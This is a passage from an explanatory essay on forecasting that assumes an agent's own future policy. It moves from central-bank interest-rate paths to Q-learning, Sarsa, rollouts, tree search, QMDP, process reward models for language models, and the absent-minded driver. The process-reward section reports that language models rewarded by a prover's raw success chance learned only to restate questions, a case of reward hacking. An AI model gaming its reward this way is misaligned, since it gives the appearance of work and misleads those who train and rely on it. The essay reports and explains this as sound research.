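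In the parcel example, the driver's policy did not affect the chance of getting through the tunnel on time. Lucas argued that the world model $\mu$ can change with the agent's policy $\pi$, because the world contains people who are trying to predict $\pi$. Data gathered under one policy may therefore support good forecasts while that policy lasts but bad forecasts of what would happen under another. Lucas accepted that existing models forecast well over short periods, but denied that this was evidence that their simulations of new policies were accurate.

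He proposed comparing rules that the public knows and understands. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, economists can't predict how people will respond. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

### Three paths for the interest rate

Central banks have mostly used one of three assumptions about their own future rates. Suppose the rate is now 4%, and inflation in two years will be 3% if the bank keeps the rate at 4%. Each percentage point added to the average rate over those two years would lower inflation at the end of them by half a point. Traders expect the rate to average 5%, while the bank expects to set an average of 6%.

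In a *constant-rate* forecast, the bank assumes a default policy of leaving the rate at 4%, and so predicts inflation of 3%. In a *market-rate* forecast, it assumes the path that traders expect, which it infers from the interest rates on loans of different lengths, and so predicts inflation of 2.5%. The market-rate forecast depends on outsiders' predictions of the bank's behaviour.

An *own-path* forecast uses the rates that the bank expects to set, and predicts 2%. This is an on-policy assumption if the bank is right about what it will do. It is also an equilibrium assumption if the bank will still want to follow the path after the public has heard about it and responded. Woodford explains why the bank may no longer want to: it may benefit now from people expecting it to act in a certain way later, but once it has had that benefit, it may prefer to do something else.

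*The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (Goodhart, 2005) sets out the case for and against each assumption. Charles Goodhart had served on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the British rate, and he thought the constant-rate assumption had been good for it. The committee disliked publishing a forecast that missed the target about two years ahead. In the example, a committee that assumes a constant rate can avoid this only by raising the rate to 6% at once. With an own-path forecast, it could leave the rate at 4% today, assume higher rates later, and still publish a forecast of 2%. Goodhart blamed the high inflation of earlier decades mainly on policymakers who did "too little, too late", which he saw as a kind of time-inconsistency. The constant-rate assumption worked against this by preventing the committee from relying on later rate rises.

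People often don't believe the assumption that rates will stay constant. A committee contradicts itself if it says it expects to raise rates and then publishes a forecast in which they never rise. The assumption also fails over long periods. When the Bank of England ran simulations much beyond two years, it had to let the rate respond to the economy to prevent nonsensical results.

Lars Svensson and Woodford favoured using the path of interest rates that the bank itself expected to set. Goodhart objected that a committee already struggles to agree on today's rate and would find it harder still to agree on a rate for each of the next eight quarters. The public might also treat the path as a promise and accuse the bank of breaking it when circumstances changed, and traders might rely on it too heavily. Svensson replied that traders can understand a conditional forecast, that New Zealand had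 published its own path with little trouble, and that a committee could use the median of its members' preferred paths. But in New Zealand the governor alone was responsible for meeting the target, so no committee had to agree on the path. Goodhart also doubted that anyone could forecast rates more than two or three quarters ahead. If he was right, publishing a longer path would make the committee appear to know more than it did.

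The market path seemed to avoid both sets of problems, and Goodhart wrote that it could be seen as "a brilliant compromise". It ought to be credible, and the committee doesn't have to agree on it or promise anything. But it is circular, because traders are guessing what the bank will do, and the bank decides partly based on their guess. It also gives the committee little help when it disagrees with the traders. If the market path leads to too much inflation, Woodford argued, the committee can't sensibly correct the forecast by changing only this month's rate, because that one change would need as much effect as changes spread over two years. It has to consider changing later rates too, which requires a forecast based on a different path.

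The Bank of England's economists saw an advantage in publishing such a forecast. In the example, traders can infer from a market-rate forecast of 2.5% inflation that the bank will probably set higher rates than they expect. If they revise their expectations, longer-term interest rates rise and inflation moves closer to 2%. Publishing the forecast therefore helps to make it wrong, as the bank intends. Goodhart accepted this up to a point, but argued that a bank would lose credibility if people suspected it of adjusting its forecast for effect, and that a large overshoot would lead people to ask why it hadn't already acted.

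Goodhart also tested whether traders' expectations were accurate, using British data from late 1992 to late 2004. Expectations inferred from government debt predicted the Bank's rate better than a constant rate did for up to about a year ahead, and worse after that. For each percentage point of change that traders expected over two quarters, the rate changed by 0.89 points on average. Over eight quarters, it changed by only 0.27 points, and their expectations explained almost none of the variation. This was partly because traders did not foresee a gradual fall in rates. Once Goodhart allowed for that trend, their expectations explained about a quarter of the variation at eight quarters. The result may therefore partly reflect the period he studied, although he cites similar findings for the United States and Japan. He suggested assuming the rates traders expect for the first two or three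 quarters, then a constant rate or a rule.

### Why banks changed their assumption

The Bank of England had published both constant-rate and market-rate forecasts for years, but gave priority to the constant-rate version until August 2004, when it began to emphasise the market-rate version. In the final version of his paper, Goodhart (2009) linked the wider move to market rates with the period from 2004 to 2006, when many central banks planned to raise rates gradually, which made it hard to keep assuming constant rates. The central banks of Norway and Sweden then followed New Zealand's in basing forecasts on their own projected interest rate paths. The dates below come from Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013), *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*.

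| Central bank | Constant rate | Market path | Own path |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | before 1997 | | from 1997 |
| Norway | 2001–03 | 2000–01 and 2003–04 | from 2005 |
| Sweden | 1997–2005 | 2005–06 | from 2007 |
| Bank of England | main forecast until 2004 | main forecast from August 2004 | |
| European Central Bank | 2001–06 | from 2006 | |
| Australia | until 2009 | from 2009 | |

### The same path can give different forecasts

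The example above assumed that a path for the interest rate leads to a single forecast for inflation. Galí (2010), in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?*, showed that this is often untrue. He began with a standard model of two equations:

$$y_t=E_t y_{t+1}-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(i_t-E_t p_{t+1}),\qquad p_t=\beta E_t p_{t+1}+\kappa y_t+u_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is output relative to its normal level, $i_t$ is the interest rate, $p_t$ is inflation, $u_t$ is a shock to firms' costs, and $E_t$ marks what people expect at time $t$. The other letters are constants. In the first equation, people spend less when the interest rate is high relative to the inflation they expect. In the second, inflation is higher when firms expect higher inflation, when demand is strong, or when costs jump.

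Now suppose the bank will keep to a fixed path for $i$ whatever happens. If people expect more inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, so they spend more and prices rise faster. Their expectation helps cause the inflation they expected, and a lower expectation could likewise help cause lower inflation. The path is therefore compatible with many inflation forecasts, just as the driver's phone call to the customer could make either of two forecasts come true.

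To get a single forecast, the forecaster must specify what the bank would do if inflation turned out differently. Galí compared three ways of doing this, each of which keeps the interest rate unchanged after a rise in firms' costs:

- **Repeated surprises.** People expect the bank to follow its usual rule, which is to raise the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Each quarter, the bank surprises them by leaving the rate alone.
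- **A spending rule.** The bank would raise the rate if inflation and output growth together went above normal.
- **A rule about expectations.** The bank would raise the rate if inflation exceeded what people had expected a quarter earlier.

Under either rule, the public's knowledge of how the bank would respond prevents the situation in which it would have to, so the rate never moves. Galí's equations and parameter values give the following effects on annual inflation, in percentage points:

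| Assumed policy | Interest rate | Quarter of the shock | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's usual rule | rises | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Repeated surprises | unchanged | +1.15 | +0.58 |
| Spending rule | unchanged | +0.81 | +0.19 |
| Rule about expectations | unchanged | 0.00 | −0.41 |

A forecaster who says only that the rate will stay unchanged could therefore predict either above-normal or below-normal inflation next quarter. Galí repeated the exercise with a larger model of the kind central banks use, and the forecasts often differed by a percentage point or more.

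For the driver with the parcel, "take the motorway and then the tunnel" was enough to determine the forecast, because nothing on the route depended on what the driver would have done in other circumstances. A central bank needs to assume a policy rather than a list of actions, because the public's behaviour depends on how the bank would respond to events that may never happen. Galí concluded that banks should base their forecasts on a rule, and saw little reason to choose any rule except the one they actually follow, which would also give the best prediction. This is a strong argument for own-path forecasts, but it doesn't solve the problem Goodhart raised about committees. If the members haven't agreed on how they would respond to events, they have no common rule to put into the forecast.

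### Whether the assumption affects accuracy

In theory, a central bank's forecasts should be most accurate when they assume the bank's own interest rate path, less accurate when they assume the market path, and least accurate when they assume a constant rate. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld tested this ranking on two central banks that published constant-rate and market-rate forecasts side by side. They used the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation and output growth from 2000 to 2010, for up to eight quarters ahead, and the Banco Central do Brasil's inflation forecasts from late 1999 to 2011, for up to five quarters ahead.

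Neither bank published an own-path forecast, so Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld constructed a substitute forecast for the Bank of England. They started with the interest-rate path that traders expected and added the changes in those expectations from the day of each later rate decision to the day after. They reasoned that these changes would gradually reveal the path the Bank had expected all along. They then estimated how differences between interest-rate paths had affected the Bank's published forecasts, and used that estimate to forecast inflation and output under their constructed path.

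In the British results, the interest-rate forecasts followed the expected order at every horizon from one quarter ahead, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. For inflation, the own-path substitute was never the single most accurate forecast. One of the largest gaps was at eight quarters, where the worst constant-rate version's typical error was about 10% larger than a market-rate version's. No difference between the central inflation forecasts was significant. For output growth, three differences were significant, but two favoured the assumption that was expected to do worse. With so many comparisons, a few significant results would be likely even if all the forecasts were equally accurate.

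The tests could easily have missed a real difference, because they covered only 44 quarters of British forecasts and most of the Bank's inflation forecasts hardly changed with the assumed rate. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld acknowledged this weakness, but argued that a difference that takes a much larger sample to detect has little practical importance. That seems reasonable for someone who only wants to know what inflation will be within two years. The method may also have favoured the own path, because later surprises could include changes of mind that the Bank had not foreseen.

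The results are weaker evidence about which assumption a bank should use when making decisions. If a committee raises its rate until the constant-rate forecast meets the target, as Goodhart described, it has less reason to change the rate later. The constant-rate assumption then becomes more accurate because the committee acted on it. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld also did not address Galí's problem. They assumed that the Bank had used the method of repeated surprises for all its forecasts, so they compared different interest-rate paths under one method, whereas Galí had compared different policies that produced the same path.

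### Practice in 2026

Central banks still disagree about which assumption to use. *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy* (Witmer and Jain, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, reports that the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Reserve Bank of Australia use market paths. New Zealand, Norway and Sweden publish varying amounts of information about their own paths, while Canada and Japan give no explicit path with their forecasts. The International Monetary Fund had suggested that Canada consider publishing one.

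Witmer and Jain urge caution. The Bank of Canada's governors decide by consensus and don't agree on a path beyond the current decision. They may find it easier to agree on an inflation forecast, because they can do so without agreeing on the rates that would produce it. The staff forecast the rate, but their forecasts help predict changes only about six months ahead. Inflation a year or two ahead can be easier to forecast than the interest rate, because the bank responds to shocks by changing the rate to bring inflation back to target.

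Their paper also gives an example of the misunderstanding Goodhart feared. During the pandemic, some people thought the Bank of Canada had promised to keep rates low whatever happened, and they didn't expect rates to rise when inflation did. In a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Ben Bernanke warned that using the market path could lead a bank to publish forecasts that are not its committee's best estimate of where the economy is heading. An own-path forecast can have the same fault if the path comes from an equation in the staff's model that doesn't describe how the committee decides.

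Since 2012, the US Federal Reserve has published a "dot plot", in which each dot shows where one unnamed policymaker thinks the interest rate will be. At the Fed's June 2026 meeting, its new chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit a dot. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reports that Warsh has long criticised *forward guidance*, meaning public statements about likely future rates, because he thinks it commits policymakers to a path even when the economy changes. Warsh set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot. Daly (2026), in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, reports that the Fed also removed forward guidance from its policy statement at the June meeting.

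Warsh complains that policymakers may follow a path because they have published it. Their forecast would then look accurate even if the economy had changed and another rate would have been better. The commentator Tim Mahedy agreed in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (2026) that Fed officials had begun to be constrained by their own forecasts, though he thought Warsh had managed the change badly. Warsh himself said that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil and didn't feel bound by them.

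Even without the dots, the Fed's other forecasts would still depend on assumptions about its policy. In June, nine of the 18 policymakers who submitted dots expected to raise the rate by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. The median forecast for inflation at the end of the year, 3.6%, combines forecasts that assume different Fed policies. The Federal Reserve (2026) was still publishing its policymakers' economic projections in September.

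## How learning and look-ahead algorithms fill in the agent's later actions, from 1989

Central banks chose which future policy to assume by debating it, and several changed their assumption more than once. In a program that learns from rewards, the programmer chooses the assumption by writing one term of an equation.

A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without knowing what its actions lead to. It acts, receives a reward, sees where it ends up, and gradually builds an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *state* is whatever part of the history matters for what happens next, such as the current position in a board game. Much of the total reward comes from later actions, so the programmer has to decide which later actions to assume in the estimate.

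### Q-learning and Sarsa

Suppose the agent takes action $A$ in state $S$, receives reward $R$ and arrives in state $S'$. It then moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new one, which consists of the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of $S'$. The two best-known rules differ only in how they value $S'$:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\big[R+\gamma\max_a Q(S',a)-Q(S,A)\big]$$

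$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\big[R+\gamma\,Q(S',A')-Q(S,A)\big]$$

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, values the new state by its best action, whether or not the agent takes it next. This is the optimal continuation assumption. Sarsa, from 1994, values the new state by the action the agent actually takes next, which is the on-policy assumption.

The driver with the parcel pays the toll 30% of the time. If the driver applies both rules to the same trips, Q-learning's estimate for the motorway approaches 0.95 and Sarsa's approaches 0.565.

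To find out which actions are good, the agent has to keep trying ones that look bad. In *ε-greedy* exploration, a common method, the agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. Q-learning's estimates converge to the values of the optimal policy however the agent behaves, provided it keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. Sarsa with a fixed $\varepsilon$ learns the values of a policy that keeps exploring, so it aims at the best policy for an agent that will sometimes act at random. If $\varepsilon$ falls to zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, for example as $1/t$, Sarsa also converges to the optimal policy.

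Q-learning's rule doesn't use what the agent did after reaching $S'$, so Q-learning can learn from another agent's record one step at a time. Methods that average whole recorded trips must reweight those trips, as the driver did with the colleague's. The same feature of Q-learning later interested researchers who wanted to interrupt a learning agent without distorting what it learned.

A third rule, Expected Sarsa, replaces the value of the next action with an average over all the actions a policy might take, weighted by their probabilities:

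$$R+\gamma\sum_a \pi(a\mid S')\,Q(S',a).$$

If $\pi$ is the agent's own exploring policy, the rule makes the same assumption as Sarsa, with less random variation. If $\pi$ always picks the action with the highest estimate, the rule is Q-learning. The programmer could also set $\pi$ to a default policy, and the agent would learn what to expect if it followed that default from the next step on.

### Walking along a cliff

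Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* compares the two rules on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns, which Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* reproduces in software. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, while stepping into the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start.

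The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 steps. A route along the top row takes 17. In the textbook's experiment, where the agent explored with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Q-learning learned the edge route, while Sarsa learned a longer one through the upper part of the grid. Sarsa's agent still received more reward per run, because Q-learning's agent sometimes fell off the cliff while exploring.

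Each random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so an agent beside the cliff steps into it with probability 0.1/4, or 2.5%. Over ten such squares, the chance of falling is about 22%. Allowing for falls, detours and fresh starts, the two routes compare as follows:

| Route | Steps | Reward without exploration | Average reward with 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | −13 | about −50 |
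| Along the top row | 17 | −17 | about −22 |

With Q-learning, the agent doesn't learn to avoid the cliff edge, however often it falls. A fall lowers its estimate for stepping down from the edge, but not its estimate for walking along the edge, because that estimate is calculated as if the agent won't step down on its next move. With Sarsa, a random step into the cliff also lowers the estimate for the move that brought the agent to that square. The agent therefore learns to avoid the edge, because its estimates reflect how it tends to act there.

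While exploration continues at this rate, Sarsa's assumption is right for choosing a route. Once exploration stops, Q-learning's is right, and an agent that had also stopped learning would lose four points a run by staying on the top row. The edge becomes the better route before exploration stops completely. A route one row above it loses two points to extra steps, and a fall loses about 100, so the edge is better once the expected loss from falls, $10 \times \varepsilon/4 \times 100$, is less than 2, or $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.8%. If the programmer reduces exploration gradually, both rules end up choosing the edge.

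The optimal continuation assumption has another weakness when the agent doesn't yet know which action is best. Q-learning takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, and the highest is likely to be too high by luck. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent can go right and get nothing, or go left to a state with many actions, each of which gives an average reward of −0.1 with a lot of random variation. Going left is worse on average, but some of those actions give good rewards the first few times, so Q-learning's agent at first goes left much more often than right. Even after long training, it goes left about 5 percentage points more often than it would from exploration alone.

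The standard remedy is to keep two sets of estimates based on different experience, choosing the best action with one and estimating its value with the other. An action that looks good in the first set by luck will usually have an ordinary value in the second.

### Improving on an ordinary policy

An agent with a model of the world can work out the consequences of an action before taking it. It could assume that it will act optimally afterwards, but finding the best action in every later state may take far too much work. Assuming that it will follow some ordinary policy is much easier, and the *policy improvement theorem* shows that this is safe.

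Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and let $q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected total reward if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. A new policy $\pi'$ picks, in every state, the action with the highest $q_\pi$. Since $v_\pi$ is an average of $q_\pi$ over the actions that $\pi$ might take, the best action is worth at least that average, so $q_\pi(s,\pi'(s))\ge v_\pi(s)$. Applying this inequality again at each later state gives

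$$v_\pi(s)\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R_1+\gamma v_\pi(S_1)]\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 v_\pi(S_2)]\le\dots\le v_{\pi'}(s).$$

Each step replaces one more of the old policy's actions with the new policy's choice, until none are left. So the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state.

Suppose the driver currently takes each road half the time and the tunnel 30% of the time, so that 63.25% of parcels arrive. If these habits continue, more parcels arrive by the back road than by the motorway, and at the junction the tunnel is better than the bridge. The improved policy is to take the back road and, if at the junction, the tunnel. Now 70% of parcels arrive. When the driver repeats the calculation with the improved policy, 95% of parcels sent by the motorway would arrive, so the driver switches to it. Alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it in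 this way is called *policy iteration*. With finitely many states and actions, it reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds.

In the first round, the driver rejected the better road because the forecast assumed that the driver would pay the toll only 30% of the time, although the same calculation was about to change that habit. The theorem guarantees that this kind of error never makes the agent worse off than before, but not that the agent finds the best policy immediately.

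An agent can sometimes choose the best moves even if it assumes a very poor policy for its later ones. In one textbook exercise, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid has to reach either of two opposite corners in as few steps as possible. If it moves at random, it needs between 14 and 22 steps on average, depending on where it starts. Forecasts that assume random later moves greatly overestimate the number of steps a good policy would need, but they rank the moves correctly. An agent that uses them to choose each move therefore never needs more than three steps, which is optimal.

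The proof requires the agent to judge by the same rewards at every stage. The planner with the film ticket judged by different rewards at different stages, so each round of Hu and Zhou's procedure left that planner with a worse film. Each self improved the outcome by its own standard, which didn't guarantee that the week-1 self would benefit.

### Rollouts in backgammon

In a game such as backgammon, a program cannot in practice calculate $q_\pi$ for every position, but it needs the values only for the moves available now, and it can estimate these values by simulation. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) describes a program that did this with a simple player that could choose moves very quickly. For each legal move, the program played out the rest of the game thousands of times with random dice, using the simple player for both sides. It then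 made the move with the best average result. Backgammon players call this kind of simulation a *rollout*.

A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and their values often differ by only a hundredth of a point. Telling them apart takes 10,000 or more simulated games per move. Even after dropping moves that were clearly bad or practically equal to the best, the program had to simulate about a million of the simple player's decisions for each decision of its own. Tesauro and Galperin ran it on supercomputers, typically using 16 to 32 processors.

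The players were tested against TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program that had learned by playing itself. Lin-1, a simple player, lost by an average of 0.52 points a game without rollouts and 0.01 with them, the latter within the margin of error of a draw. Lin-3, which had a little more information about the board, lost by an average of 0.32 points without rollouts and won by 0.04 with them.

A cheaper test used about 800 positions and measured how much each player's chosen move fell short of the best one, in points:

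| Player that completes the games | Loss per move on its own | Loss per move with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Lin-2 (about a human beginner) | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Lin-1 | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Lin-3 | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |
| TD-Gammon, games cut off after 7 steps | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |

Tesauro and Galperin were surprised by the size of the improvement, since the theory guarantees only that rollouts don't make a player worse. The assumed policy still mattered a great deal. Rollouts with random moves led to worse choices than Lin-1 made without rollouts. Better players also tended to improve by a larger factor, though the last figure is doubtful because the grades came from TD-Gammon's own rollouts.

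TD-Gammon was too slow to play thousands of games to the end, so in the last row the program stopped each game after seven steps and used TD-Gammon's estimate of the resulting position. This replaces a long simulation of the assumed policy with a learned forecast. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points a move on this test, so these rollouts may already have played better than any human.

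A rollout program does not follow the policy it assumes for its own later moves. After the opponent replies, it runs new rollouts and may choose a move that the simple simulated player would not have made. It therefore underestimates how well it will play later. In a game this does limited harm, because the simulation weakens both sides and the program only has to find the best move.

### Monte Carlo tree search

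A rollout program assumes ordinary play from the very next move, even in positions that it has already simulated many times. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which researchers introduced in 2006, uses those earlier simulations to improve the assumption. It builds a tree of positions that may arise soon and repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the tree downwards, mostly choosing moves that have done well so far but sometimes trying others.
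2. When it reaches the end of the tree, it may add a new position there.
3. From that point, it plays out the game with a fast, simple policy.
4. It uses the result to update the estimates for the moves it chose inside the tree.

The search therefore assumes increasingly good play for the next few moves, based on what it has found so far, and the simple policy after that. As the program spends more time on a position, the tree grows, and the switch to the simple policy moves further into the future.

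Tree search did much to improve computer Go from weak amateur play in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015. AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that had learned to evaluate positions, and in 2016 it beat a player who had won 18 world titles.

### Assuming that uncertainty will disappear

Backgammon players can see the whole board, but a robot may not know exactly where it is, so it has to plan with a *belief*, which gives a probability $b(s)$ for each state $s$ it might be in. Its later actions will depend on what it learns in the meantime, so forecasting requires assumptions about its future knowledge as well as its future choices.

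Exact planning of this kind is extremely expensive. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed a shortcut called *QMDP*. The agent first calculates $Q(s,a)$ as if it could always see the true state. It then averages over its present belief and picks

$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

The average reflects the agent's uncertainty about the present, but each $Q(s,a)$ assumes that the agent will know the state and act perfectly from the next step on. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that the result is an upper bound on what the agent can achieve.

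The usual test case is an agent in front of two doors with a tiger behind one of them. The agent's reward is 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the other. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and indicates the safe door 85% of the time. Suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door, and future rewards count in full. If both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger, opening one is worth −45 on average. QMDP gives listening a value of 9, which is −1 for listening plus 10 for opening the safe door, because it assumes that the agent will then know which door is safe.

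The agent therefore listens until it has heard one side three more times than the other. This is the best policy, but the agent follows it for the wrong reason. Suppose it can also stand still with no penalty. QMDP values standing still at 10, because it assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is by the next step whatever it does now. So the agent stands still, learns nothing, and repeats the same calculation and choice forever. If it followed the listening policy instead, it would earn about 5.2 on average.

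The agent resembles the naive planner who always expects to collect the reward at the next step, except that its mistake is about what it will know rather than what it will want. A sophisticated agent would predict that it will know no more after standing still than it did before.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) compares QMDP with a method that makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the agent's uncertainty can never change. Under both assumptions, the agent's actions don't affect what it will know later, so neither method gives it a reason to seek information. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025), an agent using QMDP may still learn something useful, but only from actions it takes for other reasons.

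Even so, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) describes QMDP as very effective in some domains. A robot that sees its surroundings as it drives will learn where it is without taking extra actions to find out, so QMDP's false assumption does little harm. QMDP fails where the agent must repeatedly take actions just to gather information.

### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

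Developers use rollouts to train language models too. A model that solves a mathematics problem writes out steps and then an answer. Checking the answer is easy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. Developers therefore train a second model, called a *process reward model*, to score each step. The first model can use these scores to choose between possible next steps, or learn from them as rewards.

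Having people judge the steps by hand is expensive, so a common alternative is to stop after a step, let a model complete the solution several times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), which takes eight completions per step, describes this as essentially training a value model. The score is the forecast $P(X\mid h,\pi)$, where $h$ is the problem and the steps so far, $X$ is a correct final answer, and $\pi$ is the model that writes the rest.

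*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. This formula leaves out the completing model $\pi$, although a strong model may recover from a wrong step when a weak one would not. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes the completing model in its formulas and distinguishes two kinds of label: a *soft* label, which is the share of completions that are correct, and a *hard* label, which is 1 if any completion is correct and 0 otherwise.

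The soft and hard labels reflect different assumptions about the policy. If a model succeeds from some step 30% of the time, the soft label averages 0.30. With eight completions, the hard label averages 0.94, because the chance that all eight fail is only $0.7^8$, or about 6%. The hard label is a forecast for a much stronger solver that makes eight attempts and always recognises when one is correct.

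### Choosing a different model to complete the solution

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, asked which model should complete the solutions when the aim is to improve another model, which they call the *base policy*. Their *prover* is a separate policy, $\mu$, that completes the solutions for scoring. They also changed the score. Instead of the prover's chance of success after a step, they used the change in that chance:

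$$A^\mu(\text{step})=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{after the step},\mu)-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{before the step},\mu).$$

A step that merely restates the question scores about zero, even if the prover would almost certainly go on to solve the problem.

A very weak prover fails whatever the base policy has written, and a very strong one succeeds whatever it has written, so neither can distinguish good steps from bad. One way to get a range of provers is to let the base policy make $K$ attempts and keep the best. If it succeeds from a given point with probability $p$, and a perfect checker picks the answer, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose that the base policy would succeed 10% of the time after step A and 30% of the time after step B:

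| Prover | After step A | After step B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Google's Gemma 2 models of about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the smallest model used the scores to search for solutions, a best-of-4 prover worked better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. For the largest model, the 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one. A less capable prover can therefore give more useful scores, if it doesn't rank the steps too differently from the base policy.

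Using the base policy as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because the standard training method already calculates how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average. With a separate prover, Setlur and colleagues improved accuracy by more than 6% over training on final answers alone, and needed five to six times fewer samples. The base policy became better than its provers within a few training steps, but the provers' scores continued to help. Setlur and colleagues didn't test provers that improve along with the base policy.

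They also tried rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of success, without subtracting the chance before the step. The models they trained in this way only rephrased the question and never solved it. If a prover solves a problem 90% of the time, ten restatements earn a total of 9 under this scheme, while a correct solution in two steps earns at most 2. If the reward is the change in the prover's chance, the intermediate terms cancel when one adds up the steps:

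$$\sum_{\text{steps}}A^\mu=\begin{cases}1-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{problem},\mu)&\text{if the answer is right}\\-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{problem},\mu)&\text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

For a given problem, the prover's initial chance of success is the same for every solution, so a right answer earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one, however many steps it takes.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves a general version of this. Rewarding each step by the change in expected success under any policy keeps the same behaviour optimal, whereas rewarding the chance of success itself can make worse behaviour optimal. This is compatible with the finding that only some provers help, because the choice of prover affects how quickly a model learns to produce the best solutions, but not which solutions are best.

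By 2026, newer methods were being compared with plain completion scores and Setlur and colleagues' scores, as in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026). Both scores depend on a limited number of completions. With eight completions and a true success rate of 30%, the measured rate is typically off by about 16 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* therefore treats the true rate as unknown and the completions as evidence about it. More completions would reduce the sampling error, but a low score could still mean that the step was bad or that the model completing it was weak.

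## When the world responds to the whole policy, from 1997

A backgammon rollout varies one move and keeps the policy for later moves fixed. This is harder to justify when the agent may face the same decision again and can't tell the two occasions apart, because whatever changes its choice now will presumably change its choice then too. It is also harder to justify when other people have already acted on a prediction of the agent's policy.

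### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver sitting in a bar, planning the way home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and at the second the driver won't remember passing the first, so the driver's policy is a single number, $p$, the probability of driving on at an exit.

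To get home, the driver must drive on once and then exit, which happens with probability $p(1-p)$. The probability of reaching the motel is $p^2$. The average payoff is

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

Always driving on gives an expected payoff of 1, and tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives 4/3.

Suppose the driver sets out with this policy and comes to an exit. Over many such trips, the driver would reach the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so three-fifths of all arrivals at an exit are at the first. If the driver can now choose a new $p$ and will use it at any later exit too, its value is

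$$\tfrac35\,(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25\,(4-3p).$$

This is highest at $p=1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at $p=2/3$. The driver therefore wants to exit more often than planned. Strotz's consumer abandons a plan because the weights on different dates have changed, but this driver's preferences have not changed, and the driver knew all along that an exit would come.

Changing the policy also changes the driver's belief about which exit they are at, because if the driver continues with probability $p$, the share of arrivals that are at the first exit is $1/(1+p)$. When Piccione and Rubinstein require the policy and the belief to be consistent, the only policy the driver would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. Its average payoff is about 1.19 a trip, less than that of the coin toss.

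### Changing one action at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only the choice made there, and knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit. The driver should therefore take the probability of leaving at the other exit as given, and ask whether a different action at the current exit would be better.

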